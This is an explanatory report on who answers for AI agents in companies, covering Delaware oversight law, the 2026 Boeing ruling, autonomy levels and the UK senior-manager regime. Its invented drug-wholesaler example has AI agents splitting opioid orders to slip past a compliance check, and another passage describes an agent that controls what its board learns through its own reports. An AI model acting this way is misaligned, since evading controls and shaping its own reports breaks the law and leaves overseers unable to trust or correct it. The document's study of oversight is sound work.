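# Who Answers for AI in a Company: Boards, Executives and Self-Directing AI Systems

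## Who answers for a company's decisions, and what self-directing AI changes

Corporate accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the legal duties and internal rules that determine who in a company must answer for what its AI systems do. Companies have always delegated work to employees, contractors and machines, and company law has established ways of tracing responsibility for that work to the people in charge. Companies now also delegate to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using tools such as web browsers and code editors. An agent may take hundreds of steps that no employee reviews. It is hard to say what the law should expect of directors and executives who did not choose those steps and may never hear of them.

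Few of the existing rules are specific to AI. No federal statute in the United States prescribes how a company must govern its AI systems, as Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, pointed out in June 2026. Ordinary company law is therefore the starting point. For large American companies, that usually means the law of Delaware, where about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated.

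### Who does what in a company

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. Its shareholders own it but do not run it. They elect the directors, and under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* a majority of them can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Shareholders can lose the money they put in, but they do not owe the company's debts unless their own conduct makes them liable.

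The board of directors is legally in charge of the business. In a large company, it directs management and leaves the daily work to others. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its company law, the board sets long-term plans, hires and fires senior executives, and monitors what they do. Many directors are outside directors, who have no job in the company and depend on executives for most of what they know about it.

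Boards delegate detailed subjects to committees of a few directors, which can exercise most of the board's powers within their mandate. The best-known is the audit committee, which picks the outside auditor and oversees the accounts and the company's legal compliance. The New York Stock Exchange has required every listed company to have one since 1978 (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *Audit Committee Guide*). A board can create a committee on AI safety under the same power to delegate.

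Officers, also called the C-suite, run the company day to day. The chief executive leads them, and others look after finance, technology or legal affairs. The board normally appoints the officers and can dismiss them. The chief executive often sits on the board too, and so helps supervise the management he or she leads.

Directors cannot check everything themselves, and Delaware law does not require them to. A director is fully protected when relying in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully chosen experts. All the listed sources of reports are people or groups of people. An AI agent's activity logs may well count as company records. It is much less clear from the wording whether a director may rely on an agent's assessment of its own work as on an expert's opinion.

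### Four meanings of accountability

People who call for executives to be "accountable" can mean four different things. An executive may have to explain a decision to the board, a regulator or a court. An executive may lose the post. An executive may have to pay for the damage. Or the state may punish the executive with a fine, a ban from the industry or prison.

These consequences have different triggers, so a person often faces one without the others. Shareholders can remove a director without proving fault. Damages require either a court's finding that the director breached a duty or a settlement to avoid one. Criminal punishment commonly depends on what the person knew. For example, the American offence of defrauding the shareholders of a public company, which Congress created in 2002, covers only those who act knowingly. A chief executive can therefore resign in disgrace without paying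 anything, and a director can stay on the board through years of answering questions in a lawsuit.

It also matters whether the claim is against the company or against a person in it. If a lender's AI system turns down applicants because of their race, their claim is against the lender, which made the decision, whatever software it used. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts settled a case of this kind with a student loan company whose AI models had produced unequal results by race and immigration status. Buying the system from a supplier rarely shifts this responsibility. Meson describes supplier contracts that leave most of the risk with the customer, and regulators who treat the customer as fully bound by the law regardless of the contract. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California has let job applicants pursue claims against the supplier of the hiring software,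 on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. If they win, the supplier will be liable, and the employers will remain liable too.

None of this makes a director of the lender liable to the rejected applicants. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Personal claims usually come after the company has paid fines or damages, when shareholders sue the directors and officers on the company's behalf to recover the loss. Lawyers call this a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholders have to prove fault in the defendants' own conduct, not just harm done by the company's AI system.

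Meson goes further and argues that the risk of personal liability begins when a board approves an AI tool with no plan for supervising it, even before anyone uses the tool. This is a practitioner's reading of the duty of oversight, which requires setting up ways to learn about serious risks and responding to what they reveal. The argument has some force for a bank that hands its lending decisions to an AI system, but it is weak for a company that buys a drafting assistant. In either case, the Delaware courts set a high bar for such claims.

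### Why directors rarely pay

Delaware courts start with a presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgment rule. If the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and most of them had no personal interest in the outcome, judges will not ask whether the decision was wise. *Aronson v. Lewis* is the leading statement of the rule, and Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis* lists what overturns the presumption: evidence that the directors were uninformed, acted in bad faith or acted for reasons other than the company's interest, such as a deal that benefited them. The usual justification is that shareholders want companies to take risks, and directors who feared being judged in hindsight would take too few. A director accused of carelessness is normally liable only for gross negligence, which means a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.

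Applied to AI, the rule protects a board that studies a serious assessment of an agent, questions the executives about it and approves its use, even if the agent later causes a disaster. A board that approved the same agent without reading the assessment has a much weaker defence.

Company law also limits the claims that survive. Most public companies have an exculpation clause in their charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under the Delaware Code, the clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality or improper personal gain. A charter can extend the clause to senior officers, but not for suits brought on the company's behalf, so a careless chief technology officer is more exposed to damages than a careless director.

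Indemnification means that the company reimburses a director or officer for legal costs and, in suits by outsiders, for damages, settlements and fines. The person must have acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, must have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. The company can also buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which may cover losses that the company is not allowed to reimburse.

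An example with invented figures shows how these fit together. An AI agent wrecks a customer's systems, and the customer wins $10 million from a director who had personally approved the agent's use. Her lawyers cost another $2 million, so she owes $12 million in total. The other directors conclude that she acted in good faith, and the company reimburses the full amount, leaving her with nothing to pay. The company's insurance has a $1 million deductible, so the insurer pays the company $11 million.

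If shareholders had sued her on the company's behalf and settled for the same $10 million, the company could have reimbursed only her legal costs, because reimbursing the settlement would mean paying itself. The insurer could still have paid the $10 million.

Something similar happened at Meta. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that a Delaware court had approved a $190 million settlement of claims that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors mishandled the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a breach of Facebook users' privacy. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. According to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*, the directors' insurance will pay the money to Meta, and the executives will pay nothing themselves.

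In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) searched for every case in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs that neither the company nor an insurer covered. They found thirteen in twenty-five years, only one of them after a trial. The largest payments followed frauds that ended in bankruptcy at WorldCom, where twelve directors paid $24.75 million between them, and at Enron, where ten directors paid $13 million to settle with investors. In their analysis, such payments become likely when the company is insolvent, the claim exceeds the insurance and is unusually strong, and the people at fault are also wealthy. They concluded that lawsuits harm outside directors mainly through lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations. The study is twenty years old and leaves out executives, who are closer to the decisions.

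AI may be creating a gap in directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. Berkley, an American insurer, has written what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and similar policies, covering "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The law firm Buchalter reports in *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) that other insurers are developing their own exclusions. If such an exclusion applied in the invented case, the company could still reimburse the director for the customer's claim, but nobody could reimburse her in the shareholders' suit, and she would have to pay the $10 million herself.

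### Degrees of self-direction

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers use the term for anything from a program that calls a tool to one that pursues an objective over many steps. Leading developers also differ, with OpenAI defining agents by their ability to complete tasks independently for a user and Anthropic by a model's direction of its own process and choice of tools. For accountability, the label matters less than how much the system does without anyone's approval.

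Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a scheme for grading the agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Four degrees of autonomy are enough to show what an executive loses sight of when, for example, a manufacturer uses AI to buy parts.

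At the lowest degree of self-direction, the system only makes suggestions. For example, it recommends a supplier, and a buyer places the order. A person decides on every purchase and can explain it. The executive loses only the options the system never put forward.

At the next degree, the system prepares the order and acts once the buyer clicks to confirm. The records now show a human decision for every purchase, but the buyer may have checked less carefully than the records suggest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

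Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing such requests with an automatic check, and the testers had no work of their own at stake, so the true rate for careful professionals could be higher. Neither point easily explains the decline over a session. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people do read requests that are worth reading, and that an executive would learn more from a few approvals of plans than from many approvals of individual steps.

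At the third degree, the system acts within limits. It may order from listed suppliers up to $50,000 and must ask permission for anything else. Managers no longer see individual purchases, only the exceptions. Much then depends on who set the limits and whether the system recognises when it needs permission. Feng and colleagues treat that recognition as an open problem because it can be hard to tell in advance which actions will be consequential.

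At the highest degree, an AI system is self-directing: it picks its own intermediate goals and actions over a long task, and people approve few of the steps. If it is told to keep the factory supplied at the lowest cost, it may decide on its own to renegotiate contracts, drop a long-standing supplier or set other agents to work on the bargaining. The executive no longer sees the plan, only the original instruction, the results and a log that someone may read afterwards. In the extreme version that Feng and colleagues describe, the user can watch the system and shut it down, but cannot steer it.

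Feng and colleagues also argue that the degree of self-direction is a design decision. A developer can take one model, with the same tools, and build it to ask before every action or never to ask at all. This matters for accountability because somebody chose the degree and can be asked why. That person may not have been an executive. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them had switched from approving its actions to monitoring them. The data come from one company's product, used mostly for programming. Still, they show self-direction growing through the habits of individual employees, without any decision by a board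 or an officer.

These studies all concern people who use AI systems directly. A chief executive, several layers further up, sees summaries, and a director sees summaries of those. The legal protections described above depend largely on what a person knew and how they decided, so a leader who sees less could answer for less. Lawmakers can prevent that by attaching duties to the decision to delegate, covering who may let an AI system act on its own, within what limits, and with what reporting. Two questions therefore apply to every law, bill and company arrangement in this field. What must leaders do before a self-directing system starts work? When it causes harm through steps none of them chose, what do they answer for, and in which of the four senses?

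## Delaware's duty of oversight and the 2026 Boeing ruling

The duty of oversight requires directors to try in good faith to learn about serious risks and to respond to what they learn. It comes from court decisions rather than a statute. Shareholders would probably rely on it if an AI system caused a disaster through steps that no director had approved, because there would be no board decision to challenge.

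The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets the duties its directors owe it, even if all its offices are elsewhere. Most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's judges set the standard for their directors. Some of the shareholders who sued over a 2024 accident on a Boeing aircraft began in a federal court in Virginia. That court dismissed their oversight claims and said Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, was a more appropriate place for them. Companies can reincorporate outside Delaware, however, and other states have been urging them to, arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. The law firm Skadden's commentary *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) calls the latest Boeing ruling particularly significant for that reason.

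### How the duty grew

Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 Chancery case about the directors of Caremark International, a health-care company. The court's chief judge, William Allen, reasoned that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith needed for liability. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment (Ervine 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

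Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about the bank AmSouth. Under the ruling, directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders who make the second claim usually allege that warning signs, or red flags, reached the directors and that they deliberately did nothing. In both cases, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. The court treated such a failure as disloyalty to the company, so exculpation clauses do not cover it.

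For a long time, Chancery judges dismissed almost all oversight claims at the outset. The best-known exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which involved the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, Blue Bell had a listeria outbreak in early 2015, recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. Three people died, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), and reports of the problem never reached the board.

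Chief Justice Leo Strine, writing for a unanimous court, revived the shareholders' suit. An ice cream maker depends on safe food, so its directors had to try to set up a system for reporting food safety issues to the board itself. Lawyers now call such a risk "mission critical". Strine left directors wide discretion over how to design the reporting, but that discretion did not protect Blue Bell's directors because they had no system.

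In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers when it refused to dismiss a claim against the head of human resources at McDonald's, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Pierluigi Matera, a professor of comparative law, explains in *Algorithmic Oversight* that an officer's duty covers only the officer's own area and consists largely of passing credible warnings upwards. He adds that lawyers still debate the extension. Chancery judges have nonetheless kept applying it. In early 2026 the court allowed another claim to proceed, this one alleging that directors and senior officers had ignored clear signs of sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026).

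This extension may matter more than the rules for directors at a company that runs AI agents, because a chief technology officer sees test results and incident reports that a director never will, and so receives more warnings that they could fail to act on.

### Why carelessness is not enough

Directors are liable for a failure of oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Skimming a safety report and missing a paragraph that shows the company is breaking the law is merely careless. A director acts in bad faith if he reads that paragraph, understands it and says nothing because a fix would hurt sales.

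Gross negligence is not enough to make directors liable for failed oversight. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explains that Delaware courts reserve the term "gross negligence" for conduct close to recklessness, and that oversight liability requires something worse. Directors who believed they were reasonably performing their duties are not liable, however badly things turned out. As with the business judgment rule, the reason is that judges should not second-guess a board with hindsight.

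Under *Marchand*, the absence of a reporting system can prove a state of mind because directors know they are supposed to monitor the company. If a risk is so central that no director could miss it and the board makes no effort to hear about it, a judge can infer that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The inference weakens quickly once the board makes some effort, even a poor one.

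Delaware judges also separate legal risk from business risk. Directors may decide how much business risk to accept but may not decide to break the law. In a 2022 decision about a cyberattack, a Chancery judge noted that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, although the judge could imagine an extreme case that would.

This distinction could settle many AI cases. An agent that overpays suppliers or deletes the company's own database may do enormous damage without breaking any law, and shareholders would struggle to hold the directors liable for it. But rejecting borrowers because of their race has been illegal for decades, whether or not an agent makes the decision. Directors can be sued for knowingly ignoring breaches of the company's legal obligations, so a new AI statute can expose them even if it places every duty on the company and never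 mentions directors.

Procedure makes these claims harder still. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must first ask the board to do so, or show that the board could not consider the request impartially. In oversight cases, they usually argue that most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. They must support this with specific facts before they can question any witness, and they get those facts mainly from the company's books and records, which they have a right to inspect. The outcome therefore often depends on the minutes and slides of board meetings.

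### Two suits against Boeing

Boeing's directors have faced two oversight suits over aircraft safety, both before Morgan Zurn. The first followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that no rule required managers to report on it. They also alleged that after the first crash the board treated the matter mainly as a publicity and litigation problem. In September 2021 Zurn ruled that these allegations were enough for the claim against the directors to proceed on both routes.

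The parties signed a settlement that November, and the court approved it in March 2022. Boeing received $237.5 million and had to overhaul how its board learned about safety. It created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and an internal safety organisation that reports to that committee. It also promised to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and it separated the roles of chief executive and chair.

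Then, on 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair defective rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the finished work. A federal audit later identified 97 alleged rule breaches at Boeing and its supplier. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken an agreement it had made to avoid prosecution over the earlier crashes.

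The shareholders sued ten of the twelve directors and thirteen officers. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes their theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it misbehaves, reforms and then fails again. On 13 August 2026 Zurn, by then a Delaware Supreme Court justice but sitting in Chancery for this case, dismissed the whole suit. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot file an amended version.

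The reforms had changed the evidence of board oversight. Between January 2022 and July 2024, the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times. The full board met at least every two months, discussed safety at every meeting, and heard from the chief aerospace safety officer twice a year. Directors were meant to receive reports of serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable, and other reports covered defects, repairs and employees' safety complaints. The audit committee received a yearly report on legal compliance. The safety committee met within a day of the door plug blowing off.

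Because the board received so many reports, the shareholders could hardly argue that it had no reporting system. They argued instead that the reports themselves were warnings the board had ignored, and filled 95 pages with examples. Zurn quoted with approval the defendants' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Zurn also saw a danger that, under the shareholders' argument, a board would create more evidence against itself by asking for more information.

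Zurn set strict conditions for a red flag. Directors must actually have seen the warning, and it must have pointed so clearly to lawbreaking or an approaching disaster that ignoring it would imply conscious disregard of duty. The misconduct it revealed must also resemble what later caused the harm. Reports of inexperienced workers and late parts described business risks. Reports of debris left inside aircraft and of poor control over tools were not shown to be connected to the missing bolts.

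Two other warnings are harder to dismiss. The first concerned "stamping", in which employees certify that a manufacturing step is complete. In 2022, the board's committees learned that Boeing's employees sometimes did this improperly. A year later, they learned that the rate of improper stamping had stayed steady and that the remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." Zurn called this an ongoing risk that management was working on. Management had investigated the causes, retrained staff and simplified instructions. Under Delaware law, a remedy that fails does not show bad faith.

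The second warning was more closely related to the accident. Boeing must keep records when workers remove parts, and the workers who opened the door plug kept none. The board's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the aviation regulator. But the shareholders could not show that directors knew which failures the letters and notices were about, so Zurn did not count them as red flags.

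An awkward result of this part of the ruling is that a director who receives a summary mentioning "several letters from the regulator" is less exposed than one who receives copies of the letters. The second route includes deliberately failing to monitor, so a board that chose to keep its reports vague would be at risk, but shareholders would still have to prove that it did so on purpose.

The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets it knew Boeing could not meet safely. They compared Boeing to Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive was alleged in an earlier suit to have knowingly broken mine-safety laws to save money. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing. In April 2022 managers had forecast a rate of 38 aircraft a month by the end of the year, and in December they postponed the date to the middle of 2023. Such delays supported the presumption that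 the board was acting in good faith.

The claims against the thirteen officers failed without the court examining what each had done. Because most directors faced no serious risk of liability, the board could decide for itself whether Boeing should sue its officers. A board that keeps good records thus protects itself and keeps control over claims against its executives.

None of this protected the company itself from legal claims. In May 2025 Boeing agreed with the Department of Justice to pay another $444.5 million to the families of the crash victims. A federal suit over what Boeing told investors about safety is also still pending, since a company can mislead its shareholders even when its board oversees it in good faith.

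### How settled the law is

Law firms disagree about how much the ruling changed. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, say it restates settled principles, but they represented Boeing and its directors. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, also describe the traditional view. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, see a shift, because Chancery judges had recently let more of these claims proceed.

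They mainly contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held there that a former executive's complaint could be a red flag, although courts had previously treated such complaints as mere accusations, and that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. The bank's directors had taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. McCormick found that this could support a finding of bad faith, even though the directors had not ignored the problem. That September the court also refused to dismiss oversight claims in a case about Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026).

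The facts explain much of the difference. Regions Bank's directors allegedly put revenue ahead of the law, while Boeing's were trying to fix their problems. But the disagreement over combining warnings matters for AI agents, whose failures may first appear as dozens of small oddities, such as an unexplained purchase, a skipped check or a gap in a log. McCormick's approach allows a court to consider them together. Under Zurn's, shareholders would have trouble showing that any one of them was a warning of the disaster that followed.

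On 16 July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers over users' privacy went to trial. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, believes it may have been the first Caremark trial involving a director of a public company. It ended in the $190 million settlement described in the previous section, so the judge never issued a ruling that might have clarified what directors must know and do. Cases that are allowed to proceed usually settle, so Delaware's courts have defined the duty mostly by deciding which complaints may go forward. A director who loses at that stage has not been found liable.

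### When a system raises no alarm

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis) reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI, and none appears to have done so by early December. The Court of Chancery has ruled on false statements about AI, but in a fraud case. Chancellor McCormick held that a company may be liable if it attracts investment by presenting an AI product as functional when it is not (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026). The case concerned what a company told investors, so it leaves open what directors must do to supervise an AI system that works.

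Matera has made the fullest attempt to fill the gap. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his thesis on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that AI changes the evidence directors will need but not the legal standard, so they will still be liable only for bad faith. Companies now use AI to detect fraud, sort employees' complaints and monitor compliance, so software partly determines which problems a board hears about. To show good faith, directors will need evidence that they understood where such systems were in use, put someone in charge of them, had them tested and periodically reconsidered their reliance on them. Directors do not have to understand how a model works internally, and the Delaware Code allows them to rely on experts, but Matera argues that they may not do so blindly.

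One objection is that the more opaque an AI system is, the more it would protect directors from liability, because Caremark claims depend on warnings and an opaque system may produce none. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell why a model behaves as it does, even after an incident. If a monitoring system misses a fraud, the directors have no red flag to ignore, and plaintiffs can't use the second route.

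Matera accepts that a board cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears, and that punishing the board anyway would turn oversight into liability for negligence. But he argues that directors can still learn that the monitoring itself is failing. For example, the number of alerts may fall without explanation, or the system may report no problems while regulators open inquiries and employees complain. A board that sees such signs and continues to trust the system may be acting in bad faith.

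The argument is sensible, but Matera published it in March 2026, and the Boeing ruling five months later makes it harder to apply. A fall in alerts may mean the system is failing or the company is behaving better. Under Zurn's conditions, a sign with an innocent explanation is unlikely to count as a red flag, particularly if managers have offered that explanation and the board has accepted it. Engineers would also see many of Matera's signs long before a director did. His account works better for officers, who see the raw figures, and for boards that have been told plainly that a control does not work.

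Matera is also mainly concerned with AI that monitors the business. A self-directing agent, by contrast, does the company's work and may also report on it. If the board receives only that report, it has a reporting system in form, but the agent controls what directors learn. No Delaware court has decided whether such a system counts as a good-faith effort. The reasoning in *Marchand* suggests that for a mission-critical risk, a board would be wise to have a second source of information, such as human checks on a sample of the agent's actions.

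### Two boards, one set of agents

An invented example shows how the two routes would work. A drug wholesaler lets AI agents process pharmacies' orders for opioid painkillers. Federal law requires wholesalers to watch for suspicious orders and report them. Managers instruct the agents to shorten delivery times. Large orders go through a compliance check that takes a day, so the agents start splitting them into smaller ones. Painkillers reach pharmacies that supply dealers, the government fines the company $300 million, and shareholders sue the directors to recover the money.

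In the first hypothetical case, the board receives a quarterly report on how many orders the agents processed, how many they stopped and what employees found when they checked a sample. A committee discusses each report, and the minutes record its questions. The shareholders cannot use the first route, because there is a system and the directors pay attention to it. Their case then depends on what the reports contain.

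In the spring, the report shows that the share of stopped orders has fallen from 2% to 0.5%. Managers say the agents have become better at recognising legitimate orders, and the committee accepts this explanation. Matera would call the drop a possible sign that the control is failing. A judge who followed the Boeing ruling would probably see a yellow flag at most and dismiss the suit.

In the summer, employees find forty split orders, and the head of compliance tells the board that splitting them is illegal. If the directors order a repair and ask for updates, but the repair fails, they are still in roughly the same position as Boeing's directors over stamping. If they let the agents continue until the end of the year because stopping them would reduce sales, they are much closer to the directors of Regions Bank. In that case, the shareholders' claim would probably survive, and the exculpation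 clause would not protect the directors.

Suppose instead that the board never asked about the agents or the rules on painkillers, and its minutes mention neither. A claim by the second route would fail because no warning reached the directors. The first route would clearly be available, with the directors' ignorance as the main evidence, because obeying drug laws is as central to a drug wholesaler as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

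The result changes if this board had a committee that heard regularly about compliance with drug laws, but nobody told the committee that agents had taken over the work and no director asked. The directors would have a good defence, because they supervised the agents poorly but did not utterly fail to supervise the risk. *Marchand* requires a board to try to hear about the company's central risks, but not to get a separate report on each technology that creates them. If the agents only wrote marketing emails, a board that never asked about them would face even less risk of liability.

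Finally, suppose the head of compliance learned of the split orders and hid them from the board. That officer could be liable under the McDonald's ruling. If the directors had been receiving their quarterly reports, they would probably count as impartial and would decide whether the company sues. If they had never asked about anything, shareholders could argue that the directors were too exposed to liability to judge the matter fairly, and could try to sue the officer themselves.

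## The British rule that names a responsible senior manager

Britain holds the executives of its financial firms to a stricter standard than Delaware does. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator can punish an executive for failing to take reasonable steps, without showing bad faith. Each firm must also decide in advance which executive is responsible for each part of the business. The regime has no special rules for AI but still covers it, because the manager of a business area is responsible for the work done there, whether people or AI systems do it.

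### How the regime assigns responsibility

The regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The "certification" part of the regime covers less senior staff, whom the firm itself must certify as fit for their jobs.

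The regulators define a set of senior roles, such as chief executive, head of finance and head of risk, and must normally approve anyone who takes one. A residual role covers the most senior person in charge of any other part of the business, so a firm cannot leave a department without a responsible manager. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that a firm must give to somebody. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that two managers may share one of these only in limited circumstances.

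If the firm breaks a rule, the manager in charge of the relevant activity may be personally liable under the duty of responsibility. The regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. A bad outcome alone does not prove that a manager failed either duty, and what counts as reasonable depends on the job and the size of the risk.

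The regulators can fine managers, censure them publicly or restrict their work in the industry. The FCA's rules also forbid firms from paying such fines for their managers or insuring against them. The protections that usually spare American directors from paying are therefore much weaker in Britain.

A head of lending thus answers for an AI system that decides on loans much as for a team of loan officers. There is no separate senior manager role for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Responsibility is harder to assign when one system serves several departments. The head of lending may answer for an agent's decisions, the head of technology for keeping it running and a third manager for the contract with its supplier. If their statements of responsibilities do not specify who may widen the agent's powers, each can plausibly assume that this was another manager's job.

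### TSB's failed migration

The PRA applied the reasonable steps test to a technology project in the case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. TSB was a British bank with about 5.2 million customers that still ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to build and run the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain.

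TSB made the move over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca begins with his written responsibilities. He was in charge of designing and managing the migration and of the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability and harm customers, so his responsibility was clear.

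The PRA's main criticism concerned a letter SABIS sent to Abarca on 5 April 2018. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. It wrote that three of the four had confirmed they were ready, that it expected the fourth to do so, and that it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests. The PRA found that these assurances were partly expressions of good intention or expectation, and that nearly all of them came with unfinished tasks or tests.

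Abarca did not ask for an updated letter after the tests or check whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. On 17 April he attested to the board that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation was reliable. The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration, but its papers did not include the letter.

TSB had earlier warnings too. It had moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 a report by Abarca and other executives traced some of the incidents to defects that testing had missed. The PRA faulted Abarca for not ensuring that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest of the move.

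The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's income of about £777,000 in the year before the breach ended, which came to £116,600. He settled early and received a 30% discount, so he paid £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. It had already fined TSB £27 million, which it reduced to £18.9 million when the bank settled.

Shareholders would have struggled to bring such a case under Delaware law. TSB had committees for the migration, regular board discussions and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. Similar evidence helped Boeing's directors defeat the second oversight suit against them, over the door plug, in August 2026. The PRA asked whether Abarca had good grounds for what he told the board, and the committees, discussions and reports did not give him those grounds.

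Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The case also concerned his own conduct, and the law firm Macfarlanes pointed out that it leaves open whether senior managers could be liable for misconduct by people below them. That question matters for AI agents, which are also, in a sense, below a senior manager.

### When the supplier provides AI agents

Suppose a bank's head of mortgages hires a supplier whose AI agents negotiate repayment plans with borrowers who have fallen behind. The supplier builds its agents on another company's model. A week before launch, the supplier writes to her that the agents follow the bank's policy on vulnerable customers and that it expects no trouble from the remaining tests.

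Under the reasoning in the TSB case, she could not simply pass this on. She would need the test results, a new confirmation once the last tests were finished, and some idea of how the supplier checks the underlying model. If a pilot with a few hundred borrowers had gone badly, she would have to get each fault fixed and also ask whether the supplier was capable of doing the work. She would also have to tell the board what remained uncertain.

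A well-drafted contract would not relieve a senior manager of responsibility. The PRA held that Abarca could not rely on the fact that the subcontractors' contracts met its outsourcing rules, and that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". The FCA takes the same view of AI. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's November 2026 statement that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if a third party supplies the system.

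The comparison works less well after launch. TSB's migration took place on a fixed date, so Abarca could have established whether SABIS was ready for it. An agent that passes every test in March may run on a different model by May. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, asked in a January 2026 speech what reasonable steps would look like if a model changed every week. Aveni, which sells compliance software, quotes the speech and says nobody has answered the question.

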